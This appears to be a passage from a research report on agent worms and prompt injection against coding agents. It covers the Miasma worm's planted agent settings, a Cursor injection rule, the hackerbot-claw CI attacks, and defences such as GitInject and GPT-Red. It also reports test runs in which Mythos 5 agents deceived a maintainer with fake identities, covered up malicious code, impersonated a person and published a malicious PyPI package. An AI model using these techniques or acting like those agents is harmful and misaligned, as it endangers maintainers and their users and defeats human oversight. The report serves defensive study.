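A new search found 37 more infected repositories, which by coincidence brought the number still infected back to 123. They belonged to 56 accounts, and the malware was on 665 of their branches (parallel versions of a project's code). The total was probably higher, because GitHub's code search covers only each project's default branch.

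The number of repositories overstates how many times the worm spread from one victim to another, because the worm can use a single stolen token to infect every repository the token's owner can change. The number of accounts, 56, is a better measure. But nobody has published a record of which account infected which, so we can't calculate Miasma's reproduction number.

The infections lasted partly because maintainers missed copies on other branches. The maintainers of metersphere/helm-chart, for example, removed Miasma from their default branch on 8 June, but it was still on three others on 11 June. The malicious commits were also hard to spot. SafeDep examined 808 of them, and all but three used the real maintainer's name and email address. Many had false dates, some of them years old, so they blended into the project's history. Most of the repositories that were cleaned belonged to organisations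 or developers already paying close attention to security.

Miasma changed its encryption from one victim to the next, so a search for one exact file would miss most copies. SafeDep found it through the small files that launched it, which stayed the same. Miasma varied much less than Lemmer-Webber predicted, because it changed only its packaging, not its method of attack.

The worm put stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories. Two of the accounts that Miasma and related attacks used for this held more than 430 such repositories between them, though that figure doesn't show how many people lost credentials. Microsoft also found that the malware could delete the files in a victim's home folder if someone revoked a decoy token it had planted. Revoking stolen tokens is normally the first thing a victim should do, so a victim who responded correctly could lose those files too.

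### Automatic execution and prompt injection

Miasma's main program was a file of more than four megabytes hidden among the project's settings. The worm also planted several small files to start it, each designed for a different tool:

| Tool | What Miasma planted | How the malware starts | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A settings file | The agent's software runs a command at the start of a session | No |
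| Gemini CLI | A settings file | The agent's software runs a command at the start of a session | No |
| VS Code | A task file | The editor runs a command when someone opens the folder | No |
| Cursor | A written rule | The model reads the rule and decides to run the program | Yes |
| npm | A changed test command | A person, a workflow or an agent runs the project's tests | No |

Only the Cursor rule was a prompt injection. It presented the malware as a normal setup step that the project needed. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* explains that Cursor had no equivalent of the start-of-session commands in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, so the attackers had to prompt the model to run the malware.

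Cursor's model could have refused to run the command, but the software for Claude and Gemini runs it before the user has typed anything, without involving the model. Training those two models to resist prompt injection would therefore not have helped. Press accounts often miss this difference. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*, for example, describes malware that runs automatically in all five tools.

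There are no published figures for how often Cursor followed the rule. The rule probably worked often, since coding agents in *IssueTrojanBench* usually accepted a similar request to install a package, and the triage agent in the Cline attack apparently did too.

Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code normally ask the user to trust an unfamiliar folder before they run its commands, so it is also too strong to say that they run them "automatically". SafeDep's first analysis left this out and described malware that ran with no further interaction. The trust prompt gives only limited protection, because many developers accept it without reading it. Once a developer has trusted a folder, Claude Code runs the command at the start of each session without notifying the user. Gemini CLI warns the user again if the command changes.

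The request also doesn't appear when a developer has already trusted a project and then downloads an update that contains the malware. Nor does it appear when Claude Code runs unattended, because nobody is there to answer. Automated review workflows run unattended, so a review agent that checked out an infected branch could have started Miasma on the CI runner. Anthropic's own action should now prevent this if the project's main branch is clean, because it restores the settings folder from that branch before the agent starts.

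### The 73 Microsoft repositories

Miasma's best-known victim was Microsoft, although the headlines probably overstate how far the worm got there. On 5 June, an attack using a contributor's account added the malicious files to Azure/durabletask, a Microsoft library for managing long-running tasks. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026), a StepSecurity analysis, connects this account to an earlier attack on 19 May, when someone used it to publish three malicious versions of the library's Python package.

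Kurmi gives three possible explanations for the second attack. Microsoft or the contributor may not have replaced all the stolen credentials in May. The contributor may have opened an infected project and had a new token stolen. Or the attack may have used someone else's token and put the contributor's name on the change. Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack* notes that Microsoft has not confirmed that the May clean-up was incomplete.

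Hours after the malicious change, GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four Microsoft organisations. Kurmi checked the times through GitHub's interface and found that GitHub disabled the first at 16:00:50 UTC and the last at 16:02:35. The often-repeated figure of 105 seconds therefore measures how long GitHub took to disable the repositories, not how fast the worm spread.

Miasma also may not have infected all 73 repositories. The Next Web's headline says that the worm hit them, and the title of Fadilpašić (2026), *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, is similar. But Kurmi documents a malicious change in only one repository, Azure/durabletask, and SafeDep names only one other infected Microsoft project, a collection of sample code for training language models. The remaining 71 may have contained malware on branches that the researchers did not check, or GitHub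 may have disabled them as a precaution.

Microsoft's public statements don't settle this. It told The Hacker News (2026) that it had "temporarily removed some repositories" while it investigated "potential malicious content". Microsoft later restored all of them and said they were clean, according to Windows Report.

OpenSourceMalware, which first listed the disabled repositories, initially called their connection to Miasma circumstantial and warned that the cause might not be a worm. The files that Kurmi and SafeDep found in Azure/durabletask largely remove that doubt for this repository, but not for the others.

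The takedown caused the clearest disruption. One of the disabled repositories contained the action that many projects use to deploy software to Microsoft's Azure cloud. When it disappeared, every workflow that relied on it stopped working, whether or not the developers had opened an infected project. More than 20 developers reported failures on a Microsoft forum.

### What the leaked code could do

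Within days, purported copies of Miasma's source code appeared in several GitHub repositories. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* describes code in one of them that targets branches with open pull requests. The code normally infects up to ten of these branches in each repository, or up to thirty if the worm has failed to send out the data it stole. These branches are good targets because developers and review agents are likely to open them soon.

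The code can also take over actions by moving their version tags to a malicious copy. If a stolen token has administrator rights, the worm tries to remove a repository's branch protection long enough to change the main branch.

SafeDep found that the code could add malicious settings to 13 AI coding tools. The intelligence company Dataminr put the total at 15 by including separate instruction files for the code editors Cursor and Windsurf. In the actual attacks, researchers had confirmed files for only four tools, including VS Code. These longer lists show what the code's developers intended, but not that all of it worked. The developers' notes describe several ways of spreading as untested.

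### Does Miasma count as an agent worm?

Miasma certainly copied itself from project to project within an account, but the attackers may sometimes have helped it move between accounts, which a worm must do on its own. If they stole icflorescu's token weeks before the June wave, they may have started that wave themselves with a stock of old tokens.

Miasma used Claude Code and Gemini CLI to launch its program and did not need to influence their models. It tried to control a model only in Cursor. Whichever tool launched it, an ordinary program then stole the tokens and made the copies. Kurmi says the Microsoft contributor may have lost a token by opening an infected project in an AI tool, but neither he nor SafeDep confirms that any infection happened this way.

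Miasma is better described as a credential worm that used coding agents as one of several ways in. It needed stolen tokens to copy itself into other people's projects. It could still have spread without coding agents, through npm packages, VS Code and test commands, though probably to fewer people.

ClawWorm showed in the laboratory that a malicious instruction can spread by getting one model after another to follow it, which Miasma does not show. A broader definition could reasonably include any worm that an agent's software can start. The distinction makes little practical difference to a developer who loses their tokens after opening Claude Code in an infected folder.

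### Worms since July 2026

Later worms have kept using developers' tools to start themselves. ChainDrop, which appeared in August, infected 444 npm packages. Heaton reports that the packages included basic components with around two billion combined downloads a month, and that opening an infected project in VS Code could be enough to start the worm. As with Miasma's VS Code file, this method doesn't require an AI model.

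In September, Aikido found the malware from the @antv attack in four new npm packages. ITPro reports that the file was identical to the one from May but still passed the automatic scan that npm had since introduced for new releases. The worm left settings files for Claude Code and VS Code on infected machines. It returned after 111 days, which suggests that defenders can't assume an outbreak is over just because new infections have stopped.

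A worm called testmetest was also active in October. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that the security company JFrog found it in 42 repositories belonging to 11 owners. SafeDep had initially seen it only in attacker-controlled accounts, but JFrog found genuine projects with signs of infection going back to July. The worm's main files were too large for GitHub's code search to include. The worm could start through Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code, according to dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026).

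Other worms have targeted AI tools mainly for theft. On 8 October, researchers found one in the npm package of Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the worm ran when a developer installed the package, outside Tensorlake's isolated environments. It looked for the settings files of AI development tools as well as the usual tokens, and tried to publish itself in the victim's other packages. Researchers noticed it about 11 minutes after its release, which probably limited the harm.

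Two reports in July described worms aimed at developers' systems. *Атака, которая выглядит как обычная работа ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026) describes a worm on npm that the security company CrowdStrike found could destroy files. Three days later, *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) reported on SANDWORM_MODE, which steals developers' keys and spreads through AI coding assistants. It infects Claude, Cursor and VS Code with a fake MCP server. MCP servers normally give an agent extra tools, and the agent reads the text they return, so a malicious server could influence the model as well as run code. SANDWORM_MODE may therefore be closer to an agent worm than Miasma is, if the assistants help to copy it rather than only help it reach the developer's keys.

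## Attacks on projects run by AI agents

Miasma attacked every victim in the same way. An AI agent that chooses its own next step can instead examine each project and use whichever weakness it finds, as Lemmer-Webber expected a worm to do. In 2026, agents attacked real open-source projects or sought their maintainers' trust, in some cases during security tests that reached the open internet. Nobody has reported that any of these agents copied itself or its instructions from one project to another, so these cases are evidence of what an attacking agent can do but not of how a worm would spread.

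### hackerbot-claw

Someone created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw on 20 February 2026. Over the next ten days, the account probed the workflows of at least seven projects and opened more than twelve pull requests, according to Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, an analysis by a co-founder of StepSecurity. In six of the seven projects, the attacker tried to make a CI runner download and run a program from the same server. The way in differed:

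| Project | Weakness in the workflow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a list of resources for the Go language | It ran the contributor's version of a checking script with the project's permissions | The code ran, and the attacker stole a token with write access |
| Akri, a cloud-computing project | Anyone could start it with a comment, and it ran a script from the pull request | The code ran |
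| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | It pasted the branch's name into a shell command | The code probably ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | It pasted file names into a shell command | The code probably ran |
| Ambient Code's platform | Its review agent loaded CLAUDE.md from the pull request | The agent refused |
| Trivy, a security scanner | It ran the contributor's version of a setup step with access to the project's secrets | The attacker stole a personal access token and took over the repository |
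| RustPython, a Python interpreter | It pasted the branch's name into a shell command | The shell processed the injected text, but an encoding error stopped the download |

Only the attack on Ambient Code depended on persuading a model. The other six used well-known mistakes in ordinary automation.

Sharma's totals for successful attacks range from four to six across the analysis. The detailed evidence supports three definite cases and two probable ones. In the Microsoft workflow, for example, a step that should have taken milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes. InfoQ (2026) also counts five, but includes RustPython, where the download failed.

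The attacker needed six attempts over 18 hours to steal the awesome-go token, changing approach after each failure. The token let its holder change code and merge pull requests in a project with more than 140,000 stars, but Sharma reports no malicious change there. Datadog fixed its workflows within nine hours. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 internal and external pull requests a week, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper in *When an AI agent came knocking*, so a few malicious ones could easily have gone unnoticed.

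In the attack on Trivy, someone used the stolen token to push a change to the repository without a pull request, nineteen minutes after the workflow ran. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, said the attacker also made the repository private, deleted years of releases, and uploaded a suspicious file to a marketplace as part of Trivy's VS Code extension. People who had installed Trivy through a package manager or as a container image were probably unaffected.

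### Claude's refusal

Ambient Code's review workflow was highly vulnerable to attack. Any GitHub user could start it, it ran under `pull_request_target` with a token that could change the code, and it checked out that user's files before the agent started.

On 28 February, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request that replaced 109 lines of project guidance in CLAUDE.md with instructions for the review agent to add a message to the README, commit the change, and post a false approval. The agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, refused and began its review with a warning. A second pull request presented similar instructions as the project's review guidelines. Claude refused those too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

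The workflow restricted Claude to a few commands for reading pull requests and posting comments, so it could not have committed the change even if it had obeyed. It could have posted the false approval, but it refused. Sharma concludes that this refusal was the only defence that held in the whole campaign, though the command restriction also protected the project.

In *GitInject*, the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 followed the malicious instructions in both attacks placed in CLAUDE.md. The newer model may be more resistant, but hackerbot-claw's requests were also much more suspicious. An instruction to commit an unrelated message looks stranger than one to leave some security checks to another team. Two attempts by one attacker are too few to tell which explanation is right.

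Claude's public warning also quoted the malicious instructions in full, but nobody has reported that another agent followed them.

### How autonomous was hackerbot-claw?

The account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". If that is true, one Claude model was trying to manipulate another. According to the account's README, the agent used a list of 47 kinds of workflow flaw to scan projects and test attacks. A log recorded five successful sessions in two days.

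Sharma bases the case for autonomy mainly on these statements, all of which the attacker wrote. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory sent to open-source developers, also calls the campaign autonomous. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* claims that no human operator was needed for each attack. But it says the campaign was probably the work of a penetration tester, someone who attacks systems to check their security.

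The repeated attempts and changing methods are what one would expect from an agent, but a person with a coding assistant and a list of known flaws could also have attacked seven projects in ten days. A model very probably did some of the work. It is unknown whether the model also chose the targets or decided what to do with Trivy's token.

Hackerbot-claw does not independently confirm Lemmer-Webber's prediction about changing techniques, since it was one of the events that prompted her post. It used varied methods to get in, but after that it relied on one server, which a project could have blocked, and one account, which GitHub has since removed.

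### Kai Gritun and the speed of trust

An attacker doesn't need a flawed workflow if the maintainers will accept their code. In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket, received an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender claimed to be an autonomous AI agent with at least six accepted pull requests on OpenClaw and offered to contribute to Lawson's project, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026).

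Socket says the account opened over 100 pull requests in 95 projects within days and had changes accepted in 22 of them, including Nx, the build system that attackers had compromised the previous August. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that the account did not tell the projects it was an AI, and that it cited the accepted changes when it asked maintainers for paid work.

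Socket calls this "reputation farming" and worries about what someone could do later with the reputation. The best-known precedent is XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. An attacker contributed to it for more than two years, became a maintainer, and added a backdoor that a developer discovered in 2024. Kai Gritun gained much less trust, because an accepted fix doesn't give its author the right to merge code. But an agent can build a record in dozens of projects at once, instead of spending years on one as the XZ attacker did.

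GitHub lets projects require a maintainer's approval before workflows run on a first-time contributor's pull request. An attacker can bypass this setting by getting a single typo fix merged, after which their next pull request can start the workflows without approval.

As with hackerbot-claw, the claim that Kai Gritun acted autonomously comes from the account itself. Tests whose operators kept full records provide better evidence of what agents do on their own.

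### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on simulated company networks between 25 and 28 July 2026. Each agent had to find its way into the network and complete a security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
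|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms from the fictional scenario. It found a real open-source project that matched by coincidence and wrongly concluded that the simulated network would install the project's next release. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the project as myNetwork.

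The agent submitted a genuine-looking bug fix with malicious code hidden in it, then pressured the maintainer to accept it. According to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*, it wrote to the maintainer under invented names and used a second GitHub account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found the code safe. It also timed the two accounts' comments to make them seem unrelated.

Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, became suspicious, ran the code in an isolated container, and warned the maintainer. The agent briefly controlled the container but found no credentials there. It then edited its earlier posts and claimed the malicious code was left over from development. The maintainer rejected the change and closed the pull request. Demir was not part of the project. He had gone to GitHub to build a portfolio after more than 20 unsuccessful internship applications, according to Carrier Management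 (2026). AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented a worse result.

The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It did not tell them which uses of the internet were forbidden, and it had no monitoring that could stop an action in progress. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, a mistake in the prompt also ruled out the intended way into the network, so the agent had reason to think the task was impossible within the rules.

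Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. That is a fair criticism of the test, but the conditions explain the attacks better than they explain the deception. Nobody told the agent to invent people, and AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the prompt was correct. AISI can't say how often this would happen elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The table's rates are a poor guide to how the released models behave, because those have the filters switched on.

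### Instructions for other agents

The agent behind the myNetwork attack also tried to recruit other agents. It hid an instruction in an issue telling Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to download and run a script. It then posted a fake bot message for the next agent to read, claiming that the pull request was approved and waiting to be merged. This message resembled forgery of a project's own markers, which Nakibly and Babo had not found in their census. AISI's account does not describe any outside agent acting on the instruction or the message.

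Agents in separate runs influenced one another. In one run, Mythos 5 left a GitHub token in a public post so that its malicious code could receive commands through GitHub. Agents in other runs, which AISI had isolated from one another, found the token and took over the account. They then left instructions for later agents in a shared repository.

These instructions passed between agents without human help, as they would in a worm. But AISI had started all of these agents and given them the same challenge, so they were attackers before they read the messages. A worm would have to turn a maintainer's agent that was doing ordinary work into an attacker. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

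In one run, Mythos 5 created 145 GitHub repositories and 33 releases, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. Gooding also reports that code from a malicious package ran in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating a project's dependencies. AISI found no sign that the code got out of the containers. When GitHub suspended the account, the agent appealed and pretended to be a person.

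### A malicious package on PyPI

In another test, Mythos 5 did get malicious code onto other people's machines. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which the agent had to find a secret on a fictional company's network. The company's setup instructions for new developers included installing a Python package that didn't exist. Mythos 5 created and published a malicious package with that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it.

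The prompt had told the agent that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration by Anthropic and its testing partner had left its connection open. The package was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent back the scanner's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into that company's systems.

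The agent used the stolen credentials from the machine where the test was running. In a credential worm, the package itself would have used them. Anthropic does not report that any of the 15 systems infected another. A single instance of the model carried out the attack, so stopping that run would have ended it.

Anthropic first described the incident as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the model, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers restarted the model from points partway through the attack and strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm, but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the attack partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence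 in whatever way let it continue.

Anthropic then simulated a similar exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated. That was correct this time, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

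## Defences and what they have been shown to stop

An agent worm spreads in four steps: control, change, copying and passage to another project. Reliably preventing any one of them would stop the worm, although a hijacked agent could still harm its own project. Researchers have tested defences against the first two steps on real review workflows. The evidence on the last two comes from other kinds of agents, so it may not apply to code review.

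### What GitInject measured

Isbarov and colleagues tested seven defence configurations against nine of their eleven attacks. They left out the two attacks that arrive through issues because these defences apply only to pull requests. To measure how much each configuration impaired normal reviewing, they also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, missing tests or documentation that no longer matched the code. They ran each attack and task five times.

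| Defence | Review tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
| Not storing the repository token in the checkout | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four attacks on the reviewer's judgement, theft of the Gemini key, running up the owner's bill |
| Limiting the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four attacks on the reviewer's judgement, running up the bill |
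| Removing Markdown files from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Token theft and a false approval through the description, running up the bill |
| Refusing outside authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |
| Letting the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, except that the agent could not merge |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | A false approval through the description, running up the bill |
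| The same three, plus refusing outside authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |

Maintainers can apply the token measure in one line by setting the checkout step's `persist-credentials` option to `false`. The change stopped three of the four credential thefts and did not affect the agent's work, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout step, with or without an agent. It doesn't protect the key for Google's models, which the Gemini program itself holds.

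For projects that want automatic review of outside contributions, they recommend combining the token, tool and Markdown measures. The combination completed as many review tasks as the tool limits alone, so the tool and Markdown measures apparently fail on the same task. Of the two attacks that remained, one only costs the owner money. The other puts a false notice in the description, and in the main tests it worked only on GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models. A project that uses a larger model may therefore get better results than those in the table.

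These counts cover nine selected attacks, so they don't show how often attacks in general would succeed. An attacker who knew a project's defences could also design an attack to get around them.

### Keeping a stranger's text away from the agent

The surest way to prevent a stranger from taking control of an agent is to use an author filter, which starts the agent only if the person who opened the pull request is on a trusted list. The filter stopped all nine attacks because they all came from people outside the list. But it would not help if a maintainer had already merged a malicious instruction file, because the agent would load that file when it reviewed a trusted author's work.

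The table also understates how much useful work the filter would block in an open-source project. The agents lost only one task in five, but a project that receives most of its pull requests from strangers would lose most of its automatic reviews.

Projects can put the same filter on agents that respond to issues, so that strangers can still report bugs but can't start the agent. This would have protected Cline, whose triage agent could be started by any GitHub user.

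Requiring a maintainer to approve each outsider's run also blocks every attack, but only until the maintainer approves. Isbarov and colleagues give no success rate for this defence because it makes an automatic review service depend on a person. Before approving, the maintainer would need to read the raw description and look for changed instruction files, which is already part of a review.

Removing instruction files from the checkout takes away outside contributors' best way to control the agent, while still letting it run on their pull requests. In GitInject, deleting every Markdown file from the checkout stopped all six attacks that used CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. This also hides legitimate documentation from the agent.

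Deleting Markdown files may already be too narrow a defence, because some agents now load custom commands and tools from other kinds of file. A more complete defence would exclude every file that can configure the agent, but the vendor decides which files those are and can add more with each release, so a project's own list will go out of date.

Anthropic's action restores some settings files from the project's main branch before the agent starts. This keeps the project's real guidance, but also any malicious guidance that someone has merged. Deleting the files at review time instead would remove both.

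### Removing hidden comments

A project can also delete HTML comments from issues and pull requests before the agent reads them. GitHub never displays these comments, so the agent would then see roughly the same text as the maintainers. When Nakibly and Babo replayed recorded attacks with the comments deleted, none of the models carried out an attack. An ordinary program can delete the comments, so this defence doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

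Removing hidden text does not stop attacks that use visible text, such as the issue title that apparently hijacked Cline's triage agent, or attacks in code or instruction files. It is also easy to apply incompletely, because many agents can fetch an issue or a linked pull request themselves, and the project would have to clean that text too.

Keeping hidden comments from agents mainly causes problems for projects that use those comments to coordinate their own agents. If an agent can't see that another has claimed a task, both may do it. Agents would also lose the guidance that many projects hide in their contribution forms.

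A compromise would be to delete hidden comments unless the project's own accounts posted them. This would preserve most markers, block forged ones from outsiders, and give reasonable protection against a stranger's first attack. It would protect poorly against a worm that has already infected one of the project's agents, because a hijacked agent posts through the project's own bot account and the filter would let the worm's copies through.

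### Training models to resist

The filters reduce what the model reads, and model developers also try to make the model ignore any malicious instructions that get through. The largest published effort to do this is OpenAI's GPT-Red, the automated attacker that discovered the self-copying injections.

In the training that Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*, the software takes an ordinary task and chooses a place where an outsider's text could appear, such as an email, a web page or a file. GPT-Red writes an attack for that place and refines it against the target model. It earns a reward if its final attack works, while the target earns one for resisting and for finishing the user's task. OpenAI trains GPT-Red against several targets at once because, in early experiments with a single target, it often settled on a narrow set of tricks.

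OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol resists 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues report an especially large improvement against text that imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

OpenAI also says that the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. This matters because a project gets no triage or review from a model that resists an attack by returning no answer.

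### Direct and indirect injection

The 99.95% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol covers direct injections, so it doesn't show how well the model would resist a malicious pull request. In a direct injection, as Wallace and colleagues define it, the user is the attacker and tries to override the developer's rules. For example, the developer tells the model to keep a PIN secret, and the user writes a message to extract it. In an indirect injection, the attack is in something the agent reads while working for somebody else. A stranger's instructions to a review agent are normally indirect injections.

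OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the developer above the user and the user above material that the agent fetches. The ranking helps only if an outside contributor's text arrives separately from the maintainers' request. Some workflows paste a pull request's description into the same message as that request, so the ranking can't separate the two.

The results for indirect injection vary widely:

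| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Attacks that people wrote for a public competition in 2025 | Resisted all of them |
| Several OpenAI tests aimed at developer tools and browsing | Resisted more than 97% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks and types of task that OpenAI kept out of the training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

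The last row is the most relevant to software projects because OpenAI excluded all agentic coding from GPT-5.6's prompt-injection training to test whether resistance learned elsewhere would carry over. It carried over considerably but far from completely. Wallace and colleagues chose strong attacks for this test, so an ordinary attacker would probably succeed less often. They also note that scoring errors sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100%.

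One example comes close to an attack on a repository. An agent built on GPT-5.5 was working on a web project when it read a false error message that led it to change the project's check script to download and run the attacker's program. GPT-5.6 ignored the message and ran the real checks.

None of these figures covers the route that worked best in GitInject. The training rules allow GPT-Red to alter a web page or an ordinary file, but not a privileged file such as AGENTS.md. This restriction is reasonable for a personal assistant, because a stranger can't normally edit its owner's instruction file, but in automated review a stranger can submit one with the pull request.

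The headline figure also applies only to Sol, so a project that uses the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for triage should not expect the same results.

Even a low failure rate can be a problem if the attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

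1 − 0.962¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

At 0.05%, it would be about 5%. The 98% figure is too high for an attacker who repeats one idea, because similar attacks on the same model tend to fail together. It is more realistic for an attacker who keeps changing approach.

Training could still greatly reduce a worm's spread. In the earlier example of a payload that reaches 200 projects, lowering the chance that an agent obeys from 19% to 3.8% would reduce the reproduction number from 0.95 to 0.19. An outbreak would then usually end after one or two projects, unless the attacker had tested payloads beforehand and released one that worked unusually well.

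Wallace and colleagues themselves describe robustness as "far from solved". OpenAI has also conceded, when discussing its browser agent, that prompt injection may never disappear completely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. A project therefore needs to limit the damage an agent can do after an attack succeeds.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can change

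OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent to a customer support worker who can hand out refunds. Some customers will lie, and the worker will sometimes believe them, so the company has to limit what the worker can give away.

For a review agent, the equivalent limits apply to its tools and its token. In GitInject, the tool limits stopped all four credential thefts because the agent could no longer run the commands the thefts required. Isbarov and colleagues caution that the agent still accepts the stranger's file as guidance, so an attacker can misuse whatever tools remain. The limits also may not help if the agent leaves behind a malicious file that something else runs later.

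Many maintainers start from the example workflows that vendors publish, which differ considerably. These were the settings in the versions that Isbarov and colleagues tested:

| Workflow | Does the checkout step store the repository token? | What the agent may run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reviewer | Yes | Commands for viewing and commenting on pull requests |
| Claude triage | Yes | Anything, and any GitHub user can start it |
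| Codex reviewer | Yes | Whatever Codex's standard sandbox allows |
| Gemini assistant | No | Five commands for reading and printing text |
| Cline assistant | Yes | Anything |

The two workflows with unrestricted tools respond to issues or issue comments, which almost anyone can write. A triage agent that only adds labels has little need for unrestricted tools. Maintainers who copy an example should therefore check that its permissions fit the job they want done.

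Advice-only permissions prevent automatic merging but not a corrupted review, because the model misjudges the code before those permissions apply. An agent with access to credentials can also leak them in its review comment.

A stricter design separates the agent that reads from the process that writes. Suppose the leap-year library runs its review agent without a token that allows changes. The agent passes its result to an ordinary program that holds the token, and fixed rules allow that program only to post one comment on this pull request and add labels from a short list. A hijacked agent could not commit code, approve the change or open a pull request in another project.

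Cross recommends a similar check between agents, in which a program confirms that one agent's output fits a fixed structure before another agent reads it, and suggests that this prevents injections from spreading between them. That is too optimistic if the structure includes a free-text field, which a review needs, because the program would post a copied injection as readily as a real comment. The program also can't check whether a favourable review is correct, so the separation protects the repository much better than it protects the maintainers' judgement.

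These measures resemble capability security, in which a program receives only the permissions it needs for a task. For example, a review agent might receive permission to comment on one pull request, but no token for the whole repository. Lemmer-Webber advocates this approach at Spritely, but expects it to help "only so much" with AI agents, because they mix whatever authority they have.

GitInject's results partly fit her view. Limiting the tools prevented theft but did not stop any of the four attacks on the reviewer's judgement. Her objection is strongest when an agent has several powers that an attacker can combine, and weaker when the agent can only comment on one pull request.

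### Preventing the copy

An agent limited to posting comments can still repeat an injection where other agents will read it. OpenAI hopes to prevent this by using self-copying attacks in training. According to CBINEWS, the company expects future models to resist these attacks better, but neither CBINEWS nor Cross reports a measured improvement.

Training a model to refuse malicious requests to copy text may be harder than training it not to reveal a password, because many requests to copy text are legitimate and the model has to judge the reason for each one. In *EVOMAL*, adding a specific four-line warning almost eliminated the copying of malicious skills. Nobody appears to have tested a similar warning on review agents.

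### A defence that tracks untrusted text

Zha and Wang designed a defence, RTW-A, that doesn't need the model to recognise an attack. The agent's software labels outside text as untrusted. Once the model reads such text, the software treats the model as contaminated and labels everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted too.

A contaminated agent can still summarise, classify and analyse, but the software blocks high-risk actions, such as running commands or messaging other agents, or requires a person to approve them. The restriction lasts until the agent restarts with a clean context or a check outside the model clears the text. The model isn't allowed to clear the text because an attacker might persuade it to.

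Another rule prevents tainted text from returning through a file. For each file, the software allows only this order of events:

(R↑)\* W\*

R↑ is a read that reaches a model, W is a tainted write, and \* means any number of times, including none. All reads that reach a model must therefore come before the first tainted write. Once an agent has written tainted text to a file, no agent that still has high-risk powers may load that file. Opaque reads, which never show the text to a model, are still possible.

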